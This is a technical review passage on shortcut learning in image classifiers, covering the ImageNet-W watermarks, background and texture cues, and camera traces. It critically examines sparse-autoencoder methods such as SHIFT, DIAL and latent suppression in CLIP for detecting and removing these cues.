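To measure the effect, the researchers laid a similar transparent watermark over the centre of every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W. They used the Chinese word for "shortcut" as the watermark's text, because the presence of a watermark seemed to matter more than its wording. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

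| Model | Accuracy without watermark | Change, all classes | Change, cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 |
| ViT-L/16 trained on ImageNet | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI's data) | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (LAION-400M) | 72.7% | −4.9 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 (LAION-2B) | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 |
| Average of 19 models | 78.6% | −10.7 | +26.7 |

The gain on cartons is convincing evidence that ResNet-50 learned a shortcut. With a mark across the middle of each picture, it correctly classified 44 of 50 cartons, up from 24, even though hiding part of a carton should make it harder to recognize. A fall in accuracy would be less convincing, because hiding part of an object could lower accuracy even if the classifier had learned no shortcut.

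The losses on other classes are harder to interpret. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 26.7 points overall, while the average probability it gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points. If it had classified all the newly misclassified images as "carton", it would have given that class an average probability of at most 28% on them, which seems low. The watermark probably pushed many images into other classes or hid what was in them. *Mark My Words* (Bykov, 2023) also disputes the belief that these watermarks affect only the carton class.

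Many of the SAEs described so far were trained on CLIP, so its results matter here. OpenAI's version recognized six more cartons, but the average probability it gave "carton" on the carton images rose by less than two percentage points, which is weak evidence of a shortcut. The two versions trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, recognized six and eight more cartons, and their probabilities rose by 12 to 14 points. Li and colleagues also found watermarked cartons in LAION. CLIP's overall drop in accuracy may have another cause, since written words can mislead it.

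### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Classifiers can learn several shortcuts at once. To study this, Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset of images that show city and country cars in front of city or country scenes, next to an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The scene and the object each match the type of car in 95% of the training images.

An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 97.6% accuracy when the groups had the same proportions as in training. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower on images where only the scene was misleading, 11.2 points lower where only the object was, and 69.2 points lower where both were, which is far more than the first two losses combined. A researcher who tests one cue or suppresses one latent at a time could therefore badly underestimate how much a classifier relies on shortcuts.

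Li and colleagues then trained networks with group DRO, using labels for only one cue. With labels for the object, the loss from a misleading object almost disappeared, but the loss from a misleading scene rose from 15.4 to 31.4 points. With labels for both cues, the losses were 3.6 points for the object and 10.9 for the scene.

The evidence for this effect is weaker on ImageNet. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised the watermark's gain on cartons from 30 to 36 points, but that is a difference of only three images. Retraining it on watermarked images cut the overall watermark loss from 25.4 to 5.8 points and barely changed the results for texture and background. Still, a repair can only address the shortcuts someone has thought of. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that real data contain several shortcuts and that any set of edited images covers only some of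 them.

### Having people inspect the features

Before applying SAEs to this problem, researchers looked for spurious cues in a classifier's existing features. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in its second-to-last layer, and its last layer normally uses all of them for every class. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) kept the features but trained a new last layer with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. With about 20 to 30 features per class, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

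The sparse layer was also easier to understand. In one test, people saw five of the features used for an unnamed class and had to pick which of three images the model would match most strongly with that class. They were right 63% of the time for the sparse layer and 36% for the original layer, compared with 33% for guessing.

To find spurious cues, Wong and colleagues showed people images from two classes that strongly activated the same feature. Images from one class share many properties, so using two classes makes it easier to see which property activates the feature. People linked chain-link fences to "ballplayer" and water to "snorkel". Adding a fence or water to other photographs could change the model's prediction to the corresponding class.

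For over 30% of the sparse model's errors, setting a single feature to zero corrected the prediction. This shows that one feature can cause an error, but not that the feature is spurious. The network had often detected something that was in the picture. When people saw misclassified images without the class names, they judged that the top feature for the predicted class matched the image 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a random feature.

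### Searching all of ImageNet for harmful cues

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for cues that can make a classifier predict a class even when its object is absent. For example, a bird feeder can make a classifier predict "hummingbird" when there is no hummingbird in the image.

For each class $k$, they multiply the network's features by that class's weights, so that the entries of the resulting vector $\psi_k(x)$ add up to the class score, apart from the bias. Principal component analysis then finds the directions $v_l$ along which these vectors vary most among the class's training images. Each direction contributes

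$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_i v_{l,i}\Big)\; v_l^{\top}\big(\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k\big)$$

to the score, where $\bar\psi_k$ is the class average. As with the margin of a linear bottleneck, the contributions and a constant add up exactly to the score. But the directions are orthogonal, and an image generally uses all of them, unlike the latents of an SAE.

The method also generates a picture for each direction, starting from plain grey and changing the pixels to increase $\alpha_l$. If the result shows a feeder without a bird and the network classifies it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder is probably a harmful cue. The generated pictures are only readable if the network is robust to small adversarial changes, so the researchers used a ResNet-50 trained for this robustness. One person checked ten directions per class in about 13 hours, and another reviewed the findings. They kept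 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

Neuhaus and colleagues then collected real photographs that contained a cue but not the class. Ordinary classifiers made the same mistakes as the special ResNet-50, predicting "freight car" for graffiti, "koala" for plants and "hummingbird" for bees on a feeder. ConceptScope had found that graffiti is common in freight car photographs, and these mistakes show that classifiers use it as a cue.

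For a larger test, the researchers gathered 75 such photographs for each of 100 cues and used AUROC to measure how well a classifier's scores separate them from real images of the class. The ResNet-50 used in the search averaged 0.630, and the newer ConvNeXt-L averaged 0.803. Pretraining ConvNeXt-L on the larger ImageNet-21k raised its average to 0.910.

The researchers included a photograph only if it fooled at least two of four chosen classifiers, so these scores don't show how often a feeder alone fools a classifier. The search network was one of the four, and the researchers also used its activations to rank the candidate photographs, so its low score is partly a result of the selection.

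The repair removes only the positive contributions of the spurious directions from the class score. This raised the search network's average from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points. ConvNeXt-L's average rose much less, from 0.803 to 0.819.

### How SemanticLens describes a neuron

Inspecting pictures for 1,000 classes takes days of work. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) use CLIP to automate much of it. SemanticLens describes individual neurons. The same procedure would work for SAE latents, but they leave SAEs to future work.

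For each neuron $k$, SemanticLens finds the images that activate it most. It then traces the activation back to the pixels and crops away the parts that contributed almost nothing. CLIP embeds each crop, and the average becomes the neuron's description:

$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{CLIP}(\text{crop}_i)$$

On ImageNet, 30 crops per neuron were enough for the average to settle. Because $\vartheta_k$ is in CLIP's embedding space, a researcher can search for neurons by typing a word. The match between a phrase $t$ and a neuron is

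$$s(t, k) = \cos(\vartheta_t,\, \vartheta_k) - \cos(\vartheta_{\varnothing},\, \vartheta_k)$$

where $\vartheta_t$ is the phrase's embedding and $\vartheta_{\varnothing}$ is the embedding of an empty text. A search for "watermark" in a ResNet-50 found neurons that respond to watermarks and other text on top of an image.

To audit a class with SemanticLens, the researchers list valid and spurious concepts, then find each neuron's best match in each list. SemanticLens measures how much a neuron matters for the class by tracing the class score back through the network. As an invented example, suppose a neuron that matters for "ox" has a similarity of 0.24 to "palm tree", its best spurious match, 0.10 to "curved horns", its best valid match, and 0.12 to the empty text. Subtracting the empty-text similarity gives 0.12 for "palm tree" and −0.02 for "curved horns", so the neuron appears to represent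 something other than the animal.

Some important neurons match neither list, so a person has to look at their crops. For the ox class, this revealed neurons for palm trees, Indian people and watermarks. The paper gives the same neuron number for Indian people and for long fur, so either one number is a misprint or the neuron responds to both. The watermark neuron was also important for "Lakeland terrier", "bulletproof vest" and "safe", which supports Bykov's view that the watermark problem affects more than cartons.

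### What the spurious neurons do to predictions

Dreyer and colleagues tested three of the cues for "ox" (a palm tree, an Indian person and a cart) with generated images that contained no ox. Images with only one of these cues almost always had lower ox scores than real ox photographs, with an AUROC above 0.98. When images showed all three, the AUROC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the top five predictions more than half the time. As in UrbanCars, the cues had much more effect together than alone. They did not run this test for the watermark, so its effect on the ox class is unknown.

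In an audit of 26 other ImageNet classes, predictions for every class relied partly on spurious or background concepts, such as snow for "shovel" and children for "screwdriver". The importance measure assigns shares of the class score to neurons, but doesn't show how many predictions would change without the snow.

In a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, SemanticLens found neurons for rulers, blue plasters and reddened skin. Removing 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer slightly raised melanoma accuracy on images without these artefacts, from 71.4% to 72.8%. But adding a red tint to the test images still lowered accuracy for harmless lesions by over 20%, so the removed neurons evidently did not contain everything the network used to detect red skin. Retraining the network on images with artificial artefacts added worked much better.

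### Textures and camera traces

Textures are hard to test because they usually belong to the object. One common test repaints ImageNet photographs in the style of paintings, which changes the texture but roughly preserves the shapes. In Li and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-50's accuracy fell 69 percentage points from 76% on this test, and the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP fell 61 points from 77%. On another test, which uses drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, ResNet-50 lost 56 points but CLIP lost only 6. CLIP's smaller drop may be due to many drawings in its training data, so it is hard to tell from these tests how much it relies on texture.

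The traces left by cameras and image software are even harder to study because people usually can't see them. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) examine traces of JPEG compression, resizing, sharpening and camera settings. These traces can become shortcuts because people photograph different subjects in different ways. In LAION, for example, pictures of football are taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

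To show that these correlations matter, the researchers assigned each ImageNet class a compression setting and varied how many of the class's images used it. Networks trained with stronger correlations encoded more information about compression and were less accurate on ordinary images. They also encoded more information about resizing and the camera's make, although the researchers had linked only compression to the classes.

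Stojnić and colleagues measured the effect of compression and resizing on predictions by classifying each test image according to its most similar training images. In one version of the compression test, only training images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image, and in the other, only images of the wrong classes did. A network that ignored compression would do equally well on both. In one experiment, the difference in accuracy was 2 points for compression and 6 points for resizing, and they describe the differences for a network trained on ordinary ImageNet as comparable. These effects are much smaller than the loss from a watermark.

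Reducing sensitivity to compression also reduced sensitivity to other traces, in contrast to the results of Li and colleagues. Compression, resizing and camera hardware probably leave similar fine patterns in the pixels, while a watermark and a background have little in common.

### SAE evidence is thin

There is little direct evidence that SAE latents can diagnose errors caused by watermarks. The evidence on watermarks comes from edited images and individual neurons, and the study of camera traces used linear classifiers and nearest neighbours, not SAEs. ConceptScope's latents detected labelled textures moderately well, but this doesn't show whether a classifier relies on those textures.

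An experiment on aircraft details, another kind of small cue, suggests what to expect. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on the last feature layer of an aircraft classifier and tested eight latents associated with details such as landing gear and cabin windows. For each latent, Sharma used the 50 image patches that activated it most. Blurring the patch and its neighbours changed 22.0% of predictions, compared with 4.5% for random areas of the same size. Suppressing the latent across the whole image changed none.

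Sharma suggests that the classifier spreads its evidence over several latents and positions. The images were also easy to classify, judging by the fact that blurring a single patch lowered the probability of the correct class by only 2 points on average. Wong and colleagues could correct many predictions with one feature partly because they started from errors, where the wrong class may have been only slightly ahead. A watermark latent might likewise point to the right part of the image but have little effect when suppressed alone.

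### Why these cues are hard to see in top images

A background is easy to recognize because almost any crop outside the object shows it. If a latent's top images show ten different birds on water, a person will probably label the latent "water".

The carton watermark lies on top of the carton, so a crop around it also shows cardboard. If most of the top images are cartons, a person or a language model could easily name the latent "cardboard box" and count it as legitimate evidence. Coarse patches make this more likely. Sharma's classifier divides an image into a 7 × 7 grid, so each patch covers about 2% of the picture, and a thin line of text may fill only part of a patch. Showing images from different classes, as Wong and colleagues did, would help, because a carton and a bulletproof vest have little in common apart from the watermark.

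A crop that shows a texture also shows the object it belongs to. The top images for a latent that responds to fur may all show dogs, and hiding the fur also hides the dog. To test whether a latent responds to the texture or the object's shape, a researcher has to change the texture while keeping the shape the same.

A camera trace has no particular location in an image and may be invisible. The images that most activate a latent for strong compression might show a dog, a kitchen and a football match. A person would probably call the latent meaningless, and an audit that keeps only latents with a clear theme would discard it. Comparing the latent's activations with the camera model or compression setting recorded in each file could reveal what it represents.

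In an ordinary ResNet-50, Stojnić and colleagues could predict these traces best after the third of five blocks and less well in deeper layers, so an SAE trained only on the last layer may miss part of the signal.

ImageNet-W has every validation image with and without a watermark, so a researcher could identify watermark latents without interpreting their top images. They could find the latents that become more active when the watermark is added, suppress them together, and count how many of the images misclassified because of the watermark are classified correctly again. Suppressing the same latents in the unmarked images would show how many correct predictions become wrong.

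## Switching latents off to test a suspected cue

A water latent can be active on most of a classifier's mistakes without causing them. To test whether it causes them, a researcher can suppress the latent and see whether the predictions change.

### Active latents that don't affect the prediction

The latent may merely accompany the real cause, such as the brightness of photographs of lakes, or the later layers may barely respond to the latent's direction. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* gives some idea of how common the second case is. The researchers amplified 12,000 latents in one of CLIP's last layers, one at a time, and measured how much CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words changed. Only 1,322, or 11%, passed the threshold for being steerable. Some of the others had almost no effect, and some had a small effect spread over hundreds of words.

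Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define the effect of switching off latent $j$ on an input $x$ as

$$\mathrm{IE}_j = m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(h_j = 0)\big) - m(x)$$

where $m$ is any number the model computes, such as the margin between the wrong class and the true one. The "do" means that the researcher sets the latent to zero by hand. Comparing photographs with and without water would mix in every other difference between them, while this comparison uses the same photograph twice.

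Measuring the effect exactly takes one extra run per latent, so Marks and colleagues approximate it with gradients. A single gradient can miss a large effect, as it did in the earlier invented example, where water raised the margin by 2.4 per unit of activation up to 1.0 and had no further effect above that. The water activation was 2.0. A better approximation averages the slope at ten evenly spaced points, here 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.8. The slope is 2.4 at the five points below 1.0 and zero at the rest, so the average is 1.2. Multiplying it by the change in activation, −2.0, gives −2.4, which is exactly the effect of removing the latent. (In a linear bottleneck, the latent's contribution to the margin already gives this effect.)

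If switching off a latent changes the prediction, the prediction depended on the information in that latent's direction. But when two classes are nearly tied, removing almost any active latent can change the prediction, so a few corrected images are weak evidence. Testing all four Waterbirds groups is more informative. The numbers below are invented.

| Test group | Accuracy before | Water latent off | All waterbird scores lowered |
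|---|---|---|---|
| landbird on land | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| landbird on water | 70% | 88% | 88% |
| waterbird on land | 60% | 60% | 42% |
| waterbird on water | 94% | 88% | 85% |

Switching off a water latent and lowering every waterbird score both raise accuracy on landbirds on water by 18 points. A good water latent is already zero on land images, so switching it off doesn't affect predictions for those images. Lowering every waterbird score does affect them, which shows that this edit only shifts the decision threshold between the classes.

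Waterbirds on water lose accuracy in both cases. Some were classified correctly only because of the water, so this loss doesn't show that the latent also carried information about the bird. Worst-group accuracy stays at 60% when the water latent is off, even though the test has confirmed that the classifier uses water as a cue. Raising accuracy for waterbirds on land would require switching off latents for forests or bamboo.

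### SHIFT and the nurses and professors

This way of repairing a classifier comes from work on language models. In SHIFT, Marks and colleagues rank latents by their estimated effect on a text classifier, have a person judge which ones are irrelevant to the task, and set those to zero. They can then retrain the classifier on the same data. SHIFT relies on the person's judgment, so it doesn't need examples in which the cue predicts the wrong class.

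The test of SHIFT was to tell nurses from professors by their biographies. In the training data, every nurse was a woman and every professor a man, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The resulting classifier was 63% accurate on biographies where gender and profession were unrelated. SHIFT with retraining raised this to 93%, as good as a classifier trained on balanced data.

Critics object that the task was too easy. Removing 55 latents with SHIFT, without retraining, gave 88.5% accuracy overall and 76% on the worst group. Removing only the ten latents at the model's input, which respond to particular words, gave 85.6% and 72.3%, while removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. The task does not require an SAE, since deleting pronouns and titles such as "she" and "Mr" from the training texts and training a new classifier gave 93.7% overall and 89.2% on the worst group.

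The criticism is more about the test than the method, but it also applies to images. On Waterbirds, a researcher can use the bird outlines to blank out the background and see what the classifier predicts. When that is possible, suppressing latents has to offer something more, such as working on cues that nobody can outline or delete.

### Zeroing latents layer by layer in CLIP

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* applies suppression to CLIP used as a zero-shot classifier. The researchers trained SAEs with 49,152 latents on each of CLIP's 12 layers, some on ImageNet and others on the images of the task itself. They split the training images into those with the cue, $D_A$, and those without it, $D_{\bar A}$, and selected every latent that satisfied

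$$\underset{D_A}{\mathrm{mean}}\; h_j > \underset{D_{\bar A}}{\mathrm{mean}}\; h_j + \tau$$

They set these latents to zero in one layer at a time and tried thresholds τ from 0.000001 to 1 on a validation set. Under the strict condition, they kept the threshold that gave the best overall and worst-group accuracy. Under the relaxed condition, they looked for the largest gain in worst-group accuracy and allowed accuracy in the other groups to drop by up to 4%.

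This procedure needs labels for the cue, so it can test a suspected cue but not discover an unknown one. Choosing τ also requires class labels, because the choice depends on each group's accuracy.

The Waterbirds task is the standard one. The CelebA task reverses the standard setup by classifying gender, with blond hair as the cue. For each condition, the table shows the SAE with the best worst-group accuracy.

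| Task | Latents off | Layer | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (gender) | none | – | 92.8% | 77.8% |
| CelebA (gender) | strict | 7 | 93.6% | 81.1% |
| CelebA (gender) | relaxed | 9 | 94.7% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds | none | – | 68.8% | 22.4% |
| Waterbirds | strict | 2 | 69.0% | 24.6% |
| Waterbirds | relaxed | 5 | 70.1% | 36.6% |

Layer 8 ties with layer 7 on CelebA. The paper's summary lists an overall accuracy of 71.95% for layer 2 on Waterbirds, but that figure comes from a different SAE, which lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.65%.

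The CelebA percentages are all consistent with a test set of 720 people, with 180 in each group. With those numbers, the strict condition corrects six people in the worst group, presumably blond men, and the relaxed condition corrects 16. Across all four groups, the number of people classified correctly rises by six in the strict condition and 14 in the relaxed one. If the same group remained the worst, the total number of errors in the other three groups stayed the same in the strict condition and rose by only two in the relaxed one.

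On Waterbirds, the percentages are consistent with a worst group of 642 birds, the size of each waterbird group in the test set. The strict gain is 14 birds, with a total loss of about four in the other groups. The relaxed gain is 91 birds, with a total loss of about 18 in the other groups.

The worst group is surely waterbirds on land, which makes the small strict gain easier to understand. The paper defines the cue as a water background. Latents for water should be mostly inactive on land images, so switching them off can do little for this group, as in the invented table. (The example latents in the paper show both land and water, so the researchers may also have run the selection in the other direction.)

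The researchers suggest that backgrounds are easiest to remove in early layers, before they mix with other properties, and that hair is easiest to remove later. On CelebA, layers 7 to 9 work best under both conditions. The evidence for backgrounds is weaker, because layer 2 beats layer 3 by only three birds under the strict condition, and the best layer moves to 5 under the relaxed one.

### Random latents and neurons as controls

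As controls, the researchers zeroed randomly chosen latents and applied the selection rule to CLIP's ordinary neurons. On CelebA, zeroing random latents left worst-group accuracy at 77.8% in every strict test and between 77.2% and 78.9% in the relaxed ones. With neurons, worst-group accuracy reached at most 80.6%.

The 86.7% is the best result from dozens of combinations of layer and SAE, so luck could have inflated it. But the random latents used as controls were tried just as many times. Their best result corrected the predictions for two people in the worst group, compared with 16 for the selected latents, so the choice of latents clearly mattered.

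Running activations through the SAE also did no noticeable harm here, since accuracy with random latents switched off stayed within a few images of the original model's. One exception was on Waterbirds, where switching off one set of random latents in layer 2 lowered overall accuracy from 68.8% to 64.2%.

But random latents are a weak control because most latents are zero on most images, so switching off a handful often changes nothing. The selected latents are active when the cue is present, since the rule picks those with high average activation on such images. A fairer control would use latents that fire as often and as strongly as the selected ones but don't respond to the cue, such as latents for smiles or hats. If switching those off also improved results for blond men, blondness would not explain the improvement.

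On Waterbirds, the neuron results match the unedited model's to two decimals at every layer, probably because the search settled on a τ high enough to select no neurons rather than one whose edits lowered accuracy. The unchanged score therefore doesn't show that removing background neurons is harmless or useless.

### The selection rule also picks up the class

The cue and the class are correlated in the training data, so a latent for either one can pass the rule. In the standard Waterbirds training set, 85% of the images with water show a waterbird, compared with 2% of those with land. Suppose a latent for webbed feet activates at 1 on every waterbird and 0 on every landbird. Its average activation would be 0.84 higher on water images than on land images, so it would pass with any τ below that, even though it doesn't detect the background.

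Switching off such a latent would lower accuracy on waterbirds against any background. The validation search can avoid this by choosing a higher τ, but that may also exclude weaker water latents. Comparing landbirds on water with landbirds on land would avoid the problem, because both groups are the same class.

The strict condition could also reject a latent that represents the cue, because switching it off lowers accuracy on the waterbirds that CLIP had recognized by the water. This may partly explain why the relaxed condition did so much better. When the goal is to test a cue rather than improve a model, some loss in the group that benefits from the cue is a sign that the test is working.

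The paper's experiment on misleading words makes a cleaner comparison because the objects are the same in the altered and original photographs. CLIP can classify a photograph as a tiger if someone writes "tiger" on it. The researchers added words to ImageNet photographs and compared each altered set with the originals. They used CLIP's last layer and a τ of 1, and added any latent whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with that of a selected latent. This gave 495 latents, about 1% of the dictionary.

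The next table shows accuracy on three test sets of photographs with misleading words. Defense-Prefix is an earlier method that adds a learned token to the class names and leaves CLIP's image encoder unchanged.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| latents off | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

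Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by only 0.7 points. The paper claims to beat the best earlier defence, but suppression alone does so on only one of the three sets, by one point. Still, switching off 1% of the latents raised accuracy on the Materzyńska set by 25 points, which is strong evidence that CLIP was using the words. The comparison doesn't include switching off random latents, but that would be unlikely to produce such a large gain.

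### Turning up "bearded", "blondes" and "glasses"

A researcher can also raise a latent's activation to see how a classifier responds. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) did this in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* for a single-layer classifier that predicts gender from CLIP's embeddings of CelebA faces. The classifier has an F1 score of about 0.99.

Their dictionary is a Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls. It reconstructs each embedding several times, with the 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on strongest latents, and minimizes a weighted sum of the errors:

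$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \lVert z - \hat z_i \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat z_i$ is the reconstruction at level $i$. The strongest few latents therefore have to give a rough version of the image, and the weaker ones fill in the details. Zaigrajew and colleagues matched the latents with words through CLIP, as Rao and colleagues did, and found valid names for about 140 of the 6,144 latents, so an auditor who relies on the names can test only about 2% of this dictionary.

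They then compared the activations of six named latents with the classifier's predictions. "Bearded" was stronger on faces classified as male, "blondes" was stronger on faces classified as female, and "glasses" was slightly associated with male predictions. To test whether these latents could affect the predictions, they raised each one for a photograph of a woman and a photograph of a man. Raising "bearded" or "glasses" made the classifier more likely to predict "male", and raising "blondes" made it more likely to predict "female".

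This shows that the classifier responds to these directions, but not how often they determine its predictions on real photographs. The classifier might easily label a woman with glasses correctly even with the latent at its normal level. Two photographs are too few to estimate a group's error rate, and the paper gives no accuracies for blond men or women with glasses.

The probabilities level off as the latents get stronger, and Zaigrajew and colleagues argue that these plateaus help measure the strength of each association. But in a single-layer classifier, each equal increase in a latent changes the score by the same amount. Unless something rescales the edited embedding, any latent with a nonzero weight will eventually push the probability close to 0 or 1. A better measure would be how fast the score changes over the latent's normal range.

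The three associations are also not equally worrying, because a beard is good evidence that someone is a man, but blond hair is poor evidence that someone is a woman. The result for "blondes" agrees with the CelebA suppression test above, in which switching off latents for blond hair helped CLIP's worst group, although this result came from raising the latent in a different classifier.

### DIAL and DIAL+

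Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026) try to do without labelled images in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*. Their method, DIAL, needs a description of the cue, such as "male" and "female" for a hair-colour task. They trained the SAE on the audited CLIP model's embeddings of general web images, or of medical images for medical tasks.

CLIP itself sorts the images into those that show the cue and those that don't. Each latent then gets the score

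$$S_j = \Big(\underset{\text{cue}}{\mathrm{mean}}\; h_j - \underset{\text{no cue}}{\mathrm{mean}}\; h_j\Big) \cos(d_j,\, t)$$

where $d_j$ is the latent's direction and $t$ is the text embedding of the cue. DIAL ranks latents by the size of this score and keeps the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the total. The cosine turned out to add little, since selecting by the difference in activation alone gave almost the same results.

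DIAL doesn't set the latents to zero. It removes the part of the embedding that lies in the space spanned by their directions:

$$\hat z_{\text{clean}} = \hat z - \lambda\, Q Q^{\top} \hat z$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span this space, and λ sets how much of it to remove. Suppose "water" and "coast" have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and activations of 1.0 and 0.5. Zeroing "water" leaves 0.5 of "coast", which still contains 0.3 in the direction of water. Projecting out the water direction removes that 0.3 as well. This more thorough removal worked better in their tests, but it would also weaken a latent for a duck's bill that pointed partly the same way.

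The edit applies only to images that CLIP has probably misclassified because of a cue. DIAL identifies these as images that lie closer to the centre of another predicted class than to the centre of their own, or whose nearest neighbours mostly have a different predicted class.

DIAL+ is a version of DIAL for unknown cues. For every image, it switches off one latent at a time and records which ones change CLIP's prediction. It then counts how many suspicious images each latent changes the prediction for, and treats the latents with the highest counts as spurious. It therefore uses suppression to find candidates as well as to test them. But without class labels, DIAL+ can't distinguish changes that correct an error from changes that spoil a correct answer. A bill latent that supports many correct but uncertain predictions could rank high because switching it off changes them.

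The table shows worst-group accuracy. ISIC consists of photographs of skin lesions, and FMOW of satellite images.

| Dataset | Model | No edit | DIAL | DIAL+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour) | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 78.9% | 83.5% | 83.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 73.4% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Waterbirds | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 41.4% | 52.8% | 42.3% |
| Waterbirds | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 31.9% | 68.7% | 69.2% |
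| ISIC | BiomedCLIP | 42.2% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| COVID-19 X-rays | BiomedCLIP | 44.8% | 48.3% | 48.3% |
| FMOW | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 18.1% | 19.9% | 19.2% |

The gains on CelebA and ISIC are large, and DIAL+ nearly matches DIAL without being told the cue. The difference on COVID-19 may come from a single patient, since 44.8% and 48.3% match 13 and 14 correct answers out of 29. On Waterbirds with the smaller CLIP model, DIAL+ hardly helps, and DIAL does worse than Ideal Words (60.3%), which only averages text prompts that combine the class and the background.

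The Waterbirds result for the larger model depends heavily on choices that have little to do with the cue. When Yalavarthi and colleagues edited every image instead of only the suspicious ones, worst-group accuracy was 51.6%. Two other kinds of SAE gave 41.5% and 56.0%, and an SAE trained on the Waterbirds images gave 49.3%. The classifier, and therefore its reliance on the background, was the same each time. If suppressing latents doesn't help, the classifier may still be using the cue, which the dictionary may have split up or missed.

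Yalavarthi and colleagues report no control with random latents or directions. Such a control would matter more for projection than for zeroing, because projecting out a large random space can change every embedding. On Waterbirds, they removed 90% of a space whose latents accounted for at least 65% of the total score.

### Finding the latents with 50 labelled images

A few labels can simplify the selection of latents. At ESANN 2026, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues presented a method for ordinary classifiers already trained on the biased task, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*. They train the SAE on the classifier's second-to-last layer, using the classifier's training images.

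Each image in a small set is then labeled $s = 1$ if the cue is present and $s = 0$ if not. The researchers compute the Pearson correlation between $s$ and each latent's activation, set the most strongly correlated 1% of latents to zero, and pass the SAE's reconstruction to the unchanged last layer.

Finding the latents for a cue can take as few as 25 images with the cue and 25 without it, all from one class. On ISIC, these are benign lesions with and without a coloured patch, which appears in half of the benign training images and only 0.5% of the malignant ones. Using one class also avoids confusing features of the class with the cue. If all 50 images show waterbirds, a latent for webbed feet is active in both groups and has no correlation with the background.

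The table compares worst-group accuracy with that of Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which retrains the last layer on labelled images from all four groups.

| Dataset | Network | No edit | Latents off, 50 labels | Latents off, 100 labels | DFR, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 81.8% | 83.3% | 78.4% |
| Waterbirds | AlexNet | 20.2% | 45.6% | 41.2% | 58.4% |
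| ISIC | ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 74.3% | 74.9% | 20.6% |
| ISIC | AlexNet | 38.6% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% |

With 50 labels on ISIC, suppression more than doubles ResNet-50's accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch, while DFR lowers it. DFR catches up with more labels and reaches 73.0% with 800. On AlexNet, it overtakes suppression on ISIC too, with 66.1% against 58.9%.

More labels barely improve suppression for ResNet-50. With 800 labels, suppression still reaches 74.8% on ISIC and 83.6% on Waterbirds, so finding the right latents evidently doesn't take many examples. On AlexNet, the Waterbirds result stays at about 50%, probably because the same latents encode both bird and background, or because other latents still encode the background.

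For ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, accuracy rose sharply as Ahsan and colleagues muted the first latents, then stayed flat until they had muted more than 70% of the dictionary. They interpret this as evidence that the cue and the class are well separated, since the exact number of muted latents doesn't matter. It could also mean that most latents are nearly always inactive. If muting the first 60% has the same effect as muting the first 1%, the 59% in between contribute almost nothing and can't all represent the bird.

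They report no control that mutes random latents. Muting a random 1% would probably change little for the same reason, so the control would again need latents as active as the ones they muted. The method also replaces the features with the SAE's reconstruction, which can change accuracy by itself. The sharp rise at the start of the curve suggests that muting causes most of the change in accuracy on Waterbirds, but a row with nothing muted would show whether this is also true in the other cases.

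### Damage to other groups

An improvement in the worst group can hide losses in other groups. When DIAL edits the larger CLIP model on Waterbirds, overall accuracy falls only from 83.7% to 82.6%, or about 65 birds on the standard test set. The worst group started at 31.9% accuracy. It must have been one of the two waterbird groups, because a landbird group with that accuracy would have contained more errors than the model made on the whole test set. Raising the group's accuracy to at least 68.7% means about 236 more birds were classified correctly. The other three groups together therefore had about 300 fewer correct classifications, or 6% of their birds.

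Some of the losses may be birds that CLIP had recognized only by the background, but the overall figures can't show this. If most of the losses were landbirds on water, the edit would have made CLIP worse on the other group whose background conflicts with the bird. That would look more like a shift in the boundary between landbirds and waterbirds than the removal of a cue. Researchers should report results for all four combinations of bird and background before and after an edit.

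Ahsan and colleagues use test sets with 100 images per group, which allows a rough check. For ResNet-50 on ISIC, average accuracy in the other three groups was about 84% before suppression and 85% after. This is reassuring, although one of these groups could have gained what another lost.

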